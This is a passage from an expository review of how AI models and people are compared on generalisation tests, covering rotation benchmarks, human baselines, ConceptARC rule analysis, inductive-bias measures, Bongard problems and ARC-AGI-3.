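Changing the harness worked much better. The software made four copies of each picture, turned them by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and asked the model about each copy separately. It then subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took a majority vote. One of the four copies is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o is good at recognising both. Its average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 85%. The improvement does not show that the encoder had preserved the direction, because the method would also help an encoder that could not tell left from right.

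These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer tests still find weaknesses in the models they cover. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses cards with short strings that a half turn changes into other strings, such as "81" into "18" and "pond" into "puod", and asks what a monkey on the other side of the card sees. The model has to produce the string, which makes lucky guesses rare and lets the researchers sort wrong answers by type. On the 90° mental rotation task in *Spatial-IQ* (July 2026), accuracy ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude. People who got an item right at 90° also tended to get it right at 180°, with a correlation of 0.39. For the leading models, the correlation was mostly between 0.17 and 0.23, so success at one angle predicted success at the other less well.

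## Measuring people on the same task

Benchmark authors often call a task easy for people without checking, and people often find tasks that involve rotation hard. In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave 95 people a selection of 40 ARC puzzles, and the puzzles about logic, rotations or flips tended to be the hardest. Problem 21 of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test includes rotated copies, and seven of the 20 people who tried it never learned the rule. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do.

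*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two reported no human score, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

People may also disagree with the official answers. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. The participants' answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched only 45% of the time, worse than guessing. Questions about shapes have firmer answers, but people can still misread them.

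### Average, best or pooled

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested people on all 800 public puzzles from the original ARC, 400 from the training set and 400 from the evaluation set. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave most of them five random puzzles each. People had three attempts at each puzzle and were told only whether each attempt was right. On average, 10 to 12 people tried each puzzle.

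| Measure | Training set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on the first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average success within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average success within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Puzzles that everyone who tried them solved | 18.5% | 5.5% |

An author could therefore quote anything from 5.5% to 98.8% as the human result on the evaluation set.

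The 98.8% depends heavily on how many people try each puzzle. If each person had only a 35% chance of solving any given puzzle, and ten people tried it independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or 98.7%. The figure is good evidence that ordinary people can solve nearly all the puzzles, which is how LeGris and colleagues use it, but it does not show that the puzzles are easy. They label it the "best" human score in their table, although no single person achieved it. To compare a model with this figure, an author should run the model about ten times on each puzzle and count the puzzle as solved if any run succeeds.

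A panel's majority vote can score higher than its average member. If three people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, their average score is 70%, but the majority is right 78% of the time. At least one of them is right 97% of the time.

The choice of participants also matters, because people differ widely. On the evaluation set, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had been equally able and every puzzle equally hard, about 11% would have solved all five and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Some of the spread comes from people who quit after one or two puzzles. Of the 946 participants, 242 dropped out early. Counting their missing puzzles as failures lowers the average to 55.9%, and counting them as successes raises it to 68.9%.

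The choice of puzzles can change the score too. Johnson and colleagues reported an average of 83.8%, also within three attempts, but they chose 40 training-set puzzles with small output grids.

Giving people and systems the same number of attempts does not fully match their conditions. A second attempt raised people's average by more than 12 points on both sets, but raised the score of a system built on GPT-4o only from 38.5% to 42.0% on the evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better at correcting themselves. But people knew their first answer was wrong when they made their second attempt. The GPT-4o system generated about 8,000 programs per puzzle and chose its submissions by a vote among them, so its second answer was not a response to feedback.

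### What people get to see

To find out how much viewing conditions matter, Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the image or before it as well. These are the average scores of the 100 people who took part online:

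| | 80 milliseconds | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of 20 models beat people who had a glimpse and saw the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Human scores on the RealWorldQA benchmark varied by 24 points across conditions. The answer format also mattered, since restoring the original two to five options on a subset of questions lowered human scores by 16 to 21 points.

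Published human scores can be hard to reproduce. For V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but people scored at most 60.6% in this experiment, where guessing gets 50%. The images were no more than 6.7 inches wide, so the details may have been too small to see. A model that receives the full file has information these people lacked. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and setting no time limit. If a task depends on fine detail, they advise either letting people zoom in or reporting that the display limited their score.

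### Rotating a pattern of colours or sounds

The experiments in *Space as a scaffold for rotational generalisation of abstract concepts* (eLife) suggest that rotation invariance in people depends on how they encode the pattern. It can seem to be a general human ability because people recognise a turned teapot so easily.

Participants saw or heard sequences of four stimuli and sorted each sequence into one of three categories. The stimuli came from a four-by-four grid. For one group, the grid's two axes were visual features, such as colour and spikiness. For another, they were features of a sound, such as its pitch and how fast the pitch wavered. The third group saw a star at different positions on the screen.

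Each category was a pattern of steps across the grid, such as north-east, west, south-east. If east means the next colour and north means spikier, the shape changes colour and becomes spikier, then returns to its original colour, then changes colour again and becomes smoother. Rotating the pattern a quarter turn anticlockwise gives north-west, south, north-east, so colour and spikiness swap roles.

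Participants first had 120 training trials with unturned patterns and feedback. Half of the next 210 trials used patterns turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, without feedback. Rules that use both features and rules that follow only one fit the training trials equally well, but only the first kind still works after a turn. In the example, the quarter turn changes the order of spikiness from low, high, high, low to low, high, low, high, so a person who follows only spikiness no longer recognises the pattern.

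The researchers worked out which rule best explained each person's answers on the turned patterns and set aside people who seemed to answer at random. In a second experiment, participants first practised the task with screen positions, then spent 288 trials learning which position went with each colour-and-shape combination or sound. The next day, they did the task with the shapes or sounds alone.

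| Stimuli | Preparation | People who used both features |
|---|---|---|
| Screen positions | None | 35 of 41 |
| Visual features | None | 0 of 38 |
| Sounds | None | 0 of 26 |
| Visual features | Matching them to positions | 36 of 40 |
| Sounds | Matching them to positions | 29 of 37 |

The Bayes factors for the main differences were above 100, so the data were over 100 times more likely if the groups differed than if they did not.

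In the second experiment, the training trials also included quarter turns, which might have helped. But a control group that had first matched sounds to visual features instead of positions had the same training, and most of them answered at random. A third experiment left turned patterns out of the first day's practice. Of the people who had learned positions, 16 of 32 used both features for sounds and 22 of 30 for visual features. Of the 30 who had matched sounds to visual features, only one used both.

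About 65% of people in the control groups scored above 50% at matching sounds to visual features, while a person who used only one feature would have scored 25%. Most people had therefore noticed both features, but they preferred a rule that ignored half the information. With screen positions, most people preferred the rule that still works after rotation, although the simpler rule fitted the training trials just as well. People's inductive bias therefore changed with the encoding.

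Given these results, an author cannot assume that people will recognise a rotated pattern in every encoding, though people might still be able to learn to rotate patterns of sound. The table leaves out nearly half of the sound group in the first experiment, who answered at random. A program that receives grid coordinates gets the same input in all three versions of the task, so it might do worse than people on positions and better on sounds.

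### Video games with disguised objects

An author can also make a task harder for people by changing it so that the knowledge they normally bring to it no longer helps. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) did this with a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. The researchers changed how the game looked but kept its layout and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

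| Version | Average time |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
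| All of these cues hidden at once | About 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. Many quit, and the researchers had to raise the pay.

Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent that learned by trial and error. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or where the player could walk made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers suggest that its convolutional network had a built-in bias toward treating similar-looking things alike.

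The comparison has other limits. The full game was too hard for the agents of the time, so the agent played a smaller one, and its results cover only successful runs. People also needed far fewer actions than the agent even when the objects were disguised. In a simpler game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the agent needed about four million in either case.

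Prior knowledge can also hurt people's performance. In another small game, players saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These results come from agents that started with no prior knowledge. A current model trained on human pictures and text may also expect keys to open doors, so an author who repeats the experiment can't assume that the disguise won't hurt the model's performance.

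### Images that people cannot tell apart

Some differences between stimuli are lost in the eye. Colour vision relies on three types of cone cell, each of which adds up the incoming light with different weights. If an instrument measures light in 31 wavelength bands, the eye in effect reduces those 31 numbers to three. The light can therefore change in 28 independent directions without changing the cones' responses, as long as no band falls below zero. Different stimuli that look the same for this kind of reason are called metamers. A screen uses them to show yellow by mixing red and green light.

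If two lights look identical to people but only one contains only yellow wavelengths, they are a collision pair for the question "Which of these two lights contains only yellow wavelengths?" People can do no better than chance (50%) on this question, while a program connected to a spectrometer could score 100%. The gap comes from what human eyes can distinguish, so it isn't evidence that people reason badly about colour.

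Metamers also exist for whole images. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli made pairs of images with matching texture statistics, averaged over regions that grow larger towards the edge of vision. People who kept looking at the centre could not tell the images in a pair apart, although the details further out were scrambled differently. Moving the eyes can reveal the difference, so such a limit holds only under specified viewing conditions.

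Networks have their own metamers. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated images and sounds that produced nearly the same activity in a network as natural ones, and people often could not recognise the generated versions.

A screen can also hide differences between images. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that some adversarial changes are too small to alter any colour value on an ordinary 8-bit display. A person then sees two physically identical pictures while the model receives different numbers. If only the model changes its answer, that is no evidence that the person processes images more robustly.

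### Deciding what to match

Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A baby who drops a toy may know that the toy will fall but have poor hand control. He proposes three ways to keep such obstacles from distorting a comparison.

The first is to give the machine a human limitation. Elsayed and colleagues searched for adversarial images that would fool networks even after a model of the retina had filtered the input. The resulting images also misled people, who tended to mistake an altered image of a cat for a dog when they saw it briefly.

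The second is to give people a machine's limitation. Some networks have to choose a label from a fixed list, and they label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels seem absurd to a person who can answer freely. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance.

Firestone's third proposal is that a fair test sometimes needs different items for people and machines. Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs in small steps until most people could no longer recognise the object. The final step lowered people's accuracy by an average of 71 percentage points and machines' accuracy by only 14. They concluded that people use features that machines lack. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with crops based on a network's recognition instead of people's,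 and the network's confidence in the right answer fell by 99 points. Part of this drop is automatic, because the search looks for the step at which a system goes from success to failure. The same is true of the drop in people's accuracy, so the original comparison was biased towards finding a large drop in people.

Funke and colleagues add in their checklist that researchers should isolate the mechanism they are studying, match the conditions, distinguish what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary, test whether a finding generalises, and watch for human bias in their interpretations. The last piece of advice is hard to follow. In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell closed outlines from open ones with 99.95% accuracy but fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour. They tested the network on 15 variations and wrote that people would do well on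 all of them, but they report human scores only for the original images (88%) and for white lines (91%).

For the turned-shape test with 800 items, an author would have to make at least these decisions:

| Decision | Unequal comparison | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input | People see pictures and the program receives distances | Both receive pictures, or both receive distances |
| Instructions | People read the rule and the program has to infer it | Both receive the rule, or both receive the same labelled examples |
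| Attempts and feedback | People learn whether they were right and try again | Both have one attempt without feedback |
| Answers | Only people may say "not sure" | Both choose between the same answers |
| Time and tools | People have two seconds and the program can run code that turns images | People have no time limit, and both or neither can turn the shapes with a tool |
| Items | The author keeps shapes that the program confuses | The author fixes the shapes before testing either |
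| Score | Any success among ten people counts, against one run of the program | Average against average, or any of ten people against any of ten runs |

The human test also has to be a sound experiment. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends a small pilot to check that people understand the task, easy questions that reveal inattention, and a random order of items. Members of the research team should not take part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. It also asks for a reason if the human score is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's.

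Matching the conditions still doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. Firestone checked the early finding that convolutional networks could not learn "same" against all three proposals and judged that it reflected a deep difference from people. ResNet-50 later learned the problems that the earlier networks had failed, and small networks learned similar ones after meta-learning. Firestone's checks covered eyesight, answer options and the choice of task, but not network size or training method.

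## What a failure shows about inductive bias and reasoning

Suppose a network trains on the turned-shape test and then scores 50% on familiar shapes at new angles. People who get the same pictures and examples score 95%. The author may want to reason as follows:

1. People solve the task.
2. The network fails it.
3. So the network lacks an inductive bias that people have.
4. So it does not generalise as people do.

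The first two steps need matched conditions, and the third also needs controls for missing information and misread questions. The fourth goes well beyond what the test measured, since a network can differ from people on rotation and resemble them on size or colour. A safer conclusion, though still open to objections, is that this network, trained in this way, does not extend "same shape" to new angles as people do.

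### Every learner fails somewhere

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no way of learning from examples works on every task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner finds out whether six of the kinds taste good and must predict the other two, which can turn out in four ways. Whatever it predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, one kind in two cases, and neither in the last. Every learner therefore averages 50% across the four cases, the same as guessing.

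This average treats all four outcomes as equally likely, which, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. A second version of the result does not rely on an average. In this version, every learner fails on some learnable task, meaning one on which another learner succeeds.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes an early version of this argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which can be reconstructed as follows. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, one can build a sequence that it gets entirely wrong by always writing down the opposite of its prediction. A second program can get every digit of that sequence right by running the first one and reversing its answers. If it switches to the first program's predictions as soon as a digit breaks the pattern, it can also learn every sequence that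 the first program can learn. Belot proves that failure is the normal case, since any method eventually predicts correctly only a countable set of sequences (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on an uncountable set.

The same construction works against a person whose predictions follow a fixed rule, so it is unsurprising that some task defeats a network. People's success on that task adds information, because the theorem doesn't establish who succeeds. But any two learners with different biases will disagree on some task, and an author who searches long enough will find one. The author therefore has to argue that the task matters for reasons other than the network's failure.

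Such an argument is possible because the tasks people care about are a small and unusual selection of all possible tasks. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Real data are highly compressible, whereas almost all random data are incompressible. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string is at most about one in a million. Convolutional networks designed for photographs even generalised on tables of data about online clicks and airline delays, which have no spatial structure. A general preference for simple patterns can therefore help on many real tasks, despite the no free lunch theorems.

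A simple task may not be one that matters, though. A very short program can compute the parity of 400 pixels, but few practical questions about photographs depend on that parity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that the simplicity found in deep networks is a particular type, tied to one compression method, so it is only a starting point for explaining why they generalise.

For the turned-shape test, the test's designer could point out that a robot sorting parts must tell left-hand parts from right-hand ones at any angle. It also helps to define the family of shapes and angles in advance and draw the items from it at random. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the corresponding point about success, that any claim of general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks, stated or not.

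Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to blaming the learning method alone. Many methods take both data and a model that expresses a bias, so a failure may be due to the choice of model. The convolutional networks that learned "same" only after meta-learning are a similar case, since different starting weights gave the same architecture a different bias.

### Three-bit parity

Some tasks may be unsuitable for studying generalisation because the examples don't determine the answer. The best-known dispute about this concerns parity. In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) distinguish regularities visible in the statistics of the data as given ("type-1") from those that become visible only after recoding ("type-2"). They regard parity as purely type-2.

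With three bits there are eight cases. Suppose a learner sees seven of them and has to predict 111:

| Label | Cases |
|---|---|
| Even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Odd | 001, 010, 100 |
| Held out | 111 |

In the full set of eight, each bit is 1 in two odd and two even cases, so no single bit gives any information about the answer. If 111 is held out, two of the three remaining cases with a 1 in any given position are even, so the frequencies favour "even", which is wrong for 111. The most similar cases, 110, 101 and 011, are also all even. Changing one bit always changes the parity, so whichever of the eight cases the author holds out, a learner that copies the label of the most similar case scores 0%, which is worse than guessing.

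Recoding can help, but the result depends on the code:

| What the learner records | Evidence about 111 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The number of 1s | No example has three | None |
| Whether exactly one bit is 1 | The other cases where this is false are all even | Even |
| Whether the first two bits differ, and the third bit | 001 has the same description and is odd | Odd |

All three codes fit the seven examples perfectly. So do two complete rules, "the number of 1s is odd" and "exactly one bit is 1", and the examples give no reason to prefer the first.

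Damper (1997), in *Parity is not a generalisation problem*, objected to Clark and Thornton's use of parity along these lines. In *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998), Damper argued that failures on parity show nothing about backpropagation in particular or about learning in general. Different methods fail in different ways, and one that gives the intended answer may do so by luck. Thornton and Clark (1998), in *Reading the generalizer's mind*, replied that this conclusion does not follow from Damper's arguments.

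A test item can show a learner's preference only if the examples leave more than one answer open. Damper is right that the seven examples don't make "odd" the correct answer, but if that disqualifies parity, it also disqualifies most tests of inductive bias. For example, twenty upright blue L-shapes don't determine the colour of an L lying on its side.

A better reply is to use people's answers as the standard. The author can show people the same seven examples, without mentioning parity, and ask about 111. If nearly everyone answers "odd" and the network outputs "even", their biases differ, whichever answer the author had in mind. If people are divided, or mostly answer "even", the network's failure to output "odd" does not show that it lacks a human bias. The experiment with patterns of colour and spikiness showed that people do not always prefer the rule a researcher intends.

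### Failing despite having the ability

A learner can also fail a test of an ability that it has, as Firestone's distinction between competence and performance allows. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply this distinction unfairly. They readily suspect that a language model's success is hollow, but seldom ask whether its failure hides an ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this error "auxiliary oversight" and trace it to three kinds of obstacle:

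- The test makes an extra demand. When researchers ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, it may answer badly, yet assign a higher probability to the correct sentence.
- The model has too little room to compute. Some models fail a problem when they have to answer at once and solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.
- Two processes interfere. A small network trained on a form of addition had developed a general method, but memorised answers kept lowering its test score until further training removed them.

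Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In a comparison that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Researchers can disagree about what counts as an extra demand. Language models do well on puzzles that show a change to one string of letters and ask for the same change to another, but they do worse when the alphabet is shuffled. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly without running code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

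Without a test, this defence could excuse any failure. Anyone who blames an obstacle should identify it, remove it and show that the score rises. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more systematic approach, in which a program generates new versions of a task in equivalent wordings and varies their difficulty to find where answers stop being correct and consistent. For a task with rotated shapes, a benchmark author could vary the angle and the number of corners. Failures that start at 50° regardless of the number of corners would suggest that rotation is the problem, while failures that start at ten corners regardless of the angle would suggest that the problem is the complexity of the shapes.

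Millière and Rathkopf's second charge is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a solution because people would have found it differently. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general method is competent at addition, while one that looks up memorised sums is not. They also consider the objection that people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and so the only possible yardstick. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but not a requirement for every thinking system.

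Whether it is biased for a benchmark to compare a network with people depends on the claim being tested. The comparison is not biased if the claim is that the network does not generalise as people do, because people are part of that claim. If the claim is that the network cannot reason, a difference from people isn't enough, and there must also be evidence that the network's method fails on new cases.

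### Right and wrong answers on ConceptARC

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for both kinds of mismatch between scores and abilities. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people, each about one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. Three models received the grids either as pictures or as text in which the numbers 0 to 9 stand for colours, and had to return both the output grid and the rule behind it.

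The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. These are the results when the models could run Python code:

| | Correct grids | Intended rule, with a correct or incorrect grid | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
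| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| People, pictures | 73% | At least 54% | 7.3% |

The first two columns are shares of all puzzles, and the last is a share of the correct grids. The last column is less reliable for Claude and Gemini with pictures, because each produced only about 30 correct grids.

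When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini stated the rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. Misreading the pictures was a large part of the problem, as it was on other ARC-style puzzles, and the researchers found signs of it in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A benchmark designer who saw only Gemini's 5.8% accuracy might have concluded that it lacked the concepts.

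On text, o3 scored about 20 points higher than Claude, even though the two models stated the intended rule equally often. About half of o3's lead came from applying the intended rule more reliably, and the other half came from producing correct grids while stating other rules. The strict output format also lowered Claude's score on text without Python, which rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted grids with brackets, commas or other small departures from the format.

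Many of the unintended rules came from the encoding. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary, and people never saw them because they worked from pictures. As Beger and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they received the text. The gap between about 27% and 7% therefore can't be attributed to bias alone, because the encodings also differed. A benchmark author could check a model for this shortcut by renumbering the colours. If the model doesn't use the shortcut, only the colour numbers in its output should change.

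The human figures are also incomplete, because the researchers had no rules for people's incorrect grids and could not classify 19% of the rules for correct ones. If the unclassified rules resembled the others, people found the intended rule in at least 67% of the puzzles, compared with about 57% for o3 and Claude on text. This difference is smaller than the last column suggests.

A stated rule is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. The rules matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of cases, but a model could write a matching rule after finding the answer in another way. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only 54–56% of them. One attempt is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has or lacks the concept.

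Judging which rules count as unintended also risks the chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf describe. For a puzzle about removing what lies outside a shape, Gemini's rule was to delete a coloured cell if it touches empty space connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this as a substitute for the idea of containment, but connection to the edge is a general test of whether empty space is outside a closed shape. The rule fails instead on thick objects, because it would leave the middle cells, which touch only other coloured cells. A new puzzle with a thick object outside the shape would show whether the model follows this rule, without anyone having to judge how human the rule sounds.

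All three models date from 2025, so the scores say little about current ones.

### Measuring bias in bits

The third step of the author's inference would be stronger if someone could measure how much inductive bias a task requires. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose such a measure:

I = −log₂ P(a rule does well on the test, given that it fits the training examples).

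In the parity example, two rules fit the seven cases and one gives the right answer for 111. If both rules are equally likely, the probability of choosing the right one is 1/2 and the task requires 1 bit of bias. The oatmeal example leaves four possibilities and requires 2 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Boopathy and colleagues say that their definition doesn't specify which form of bias a task needs. In the parity example, the task still requires 1 bit if the author decides that the correct rule is "exactly one bit is 1". The measure is the same for both rules, although people may strongly prefer one of them.

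For real tasks, they start from a vast set of mathematical functions and estimate an upper bound on the required bias. The estimate grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. It is about 10¹⁶ bits for recognising handwritten digits, 10⁴¹ for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and 10¹⁴⁵ for learning new handwritten characters from one example each. These figures are far larger than the size of any model, and the researchers offer them as a guide to trends.

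Random noise in the inputs greatly increases the inductive bias a task requires, because each pixel can then vary separately. Boopathy and colleagues recommend adding noise to make benchmarks more demanding. But suppose an author adds faint static to large drawings of triangles. The estimate of required bias can rise enormously, even though the learner only needs a preference for averaging neighbouring pixels, which a simple blur filter provides. A task can therefore require a great deal of inductive bias without requiring anything distinctively human.

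The numbers also depend heavily on which rules count as possible. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) replaced the upper bounds with direct estimates. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the figure fell from 3.43 × 10³² bits to 2,670 when the researchers drew candidate rules from a broad family of smooth functions, and to 327 when they drew them from trained neural networks, which already favour many of the rules that work. Rules that do well are too rare to find by sampling, so the researchers fitted a curve to the errors of the rules they sampled and extrapolated.

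They also estimated how much bias particular models contribute. On photographs of house numbers, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, contributed 67.5 bits, and DenseNet, a later one, contributed 507. Each figure is calculated from the model's error rate on the test, so two models with the same error rate get the same figure, even if one recognises the shape of a digit and the other relies on the background. The figure adds no evidence about which bias a system has if the author already knows the system's score.

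*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a single number cannot distinguish between competing explanations of how a bias arises. It proposes writing down candidate biases and estimating from trained models how strongly each one applies.

A benchmark author can similarly compare errors item by item. On the three-by-three grid, the template learner mistakes one turned L for a J every time and guesses on the other two. A learner that has learned nothing guesses on all three, and one that follows the shape's path gets all three right. People's answers to the same items would show which of these rules, if any, describes how people respond.

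## What success shows about human-level generalisation

A developer can make a program pass a test for one missing property by adding that property to its input. A program that receives only a triangle's three distances scores 25% when asked which way the triangle points. If it also receives the direction from the triangle's centre to its sharpest corner, it scores 100%, but it is no better at anything else and still has to guess the triangle's colour.

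One remedy is a suite of tasks in which the needed property varies and the solver isn't told what it is. Adding one property to the representation then helps with only one kind of task. To do well on the others, the solver has to work out what to record about each input, which amounts to forming its own representation.

### Bongard's hundred problems

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published an early suite of this kind in 1967, as 100 visual puzzles at the end of a book on pattern recognition. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find a rule that all the pictures on one side follow and all the others break. One puzzle has triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right, and another has large shapes on the left and small ones on the right. Bongard-LOGO, the set in which GPT-4o misread so many pictures, is computer-generated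 and based on Bongard's puzzles.

Alexandre Linhares argued in 2000 that no fixed list of objects and features is enough for such puzzles. A ring made of small triangles, for example, belongs with the circles under one rule, with the triangles under another, and with pictures of many objects under a third. The useful description depends on the other eleven pictures, so a program that settles on a description before comparing the pictures may discard the description it needs.

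Any short list of features must give many different pictures the same description. Twenty yes-or-no features allow only about a million descriptions, while even a 10 by 10 grid of black and white pixels allows about 10³⁰ pictures. An author can build a new puzzle from pictures that share a description.

Raw pixels avoid the collisions but leave the solver with a vast choice of properties, and twelve pictures do little to narrow it. If a feature is unrelated to the rule and each picture has it with probability ½, it still separates the two sides perfectly once in 2,048 cases. A program that tries a million such features will find about 490 false rules, so it also needs an inductive bias that ranks the intended rule above them.

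In the 1990s, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano's program RF4 solved 41 of the 100 puzzles by searching for logical formulas. But people had described every picture by hand, so they had already chosen what to record. Harry Foundalis's 2006 program Phaeaco started from the pixels and solved about ten. The two programs differ in other ways, but Phaeaco's lower score is consistent with the idea that much of the difficulty is in choosing the description.

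In 2018 Stefan Depeweg, Constantin Rothkopf and Frank Jäkel automated the descriptions with a fixed visual language. Their program found the shapes in each picture, described them in this language, and searched for rules written in it. It also took into account that Bongard had picked the pictures to make each rule clear. The language could express the rules of fewer than half of the puzzles. More computation would not have helped with the others, because a language that cannot describe symmetry, for example, cannot state a rule about it. Someone could extend the language, but the next puzzle designer could then pick another property that it cannot describe.

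### From puzzles to games

Developers can also prepare for a varied suite by training on so many similar tasks that few test items are really new. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) believes that this happened to the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta) even though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This shows that Gemini had learned about the format in training, but not how much of its score came from that.

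ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Twenty-five are public, 55 are "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 are reserved for the yearly competition. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

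The games may rely only on what the foundation calls core knowledge: objects, simple geometry (including rotation), basic physics, and the recognition that some things pursue goals. The foundation bans letters, numbers, pictures of keys and conventions such as green for "go", which removes much of the knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' video game. It also used random players as a blind baseline. Apart from the easy first levels, a random player should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of the game ls20.

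The suite has a formal test of novelty as well. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. This is a weak requirement. Let A and B be the lengths of the shortest programs for the two games. A program that solves both can't be shorter than either A or B, so

length of the joint program ≥ max(A, B) ≥ (A + B)/2.

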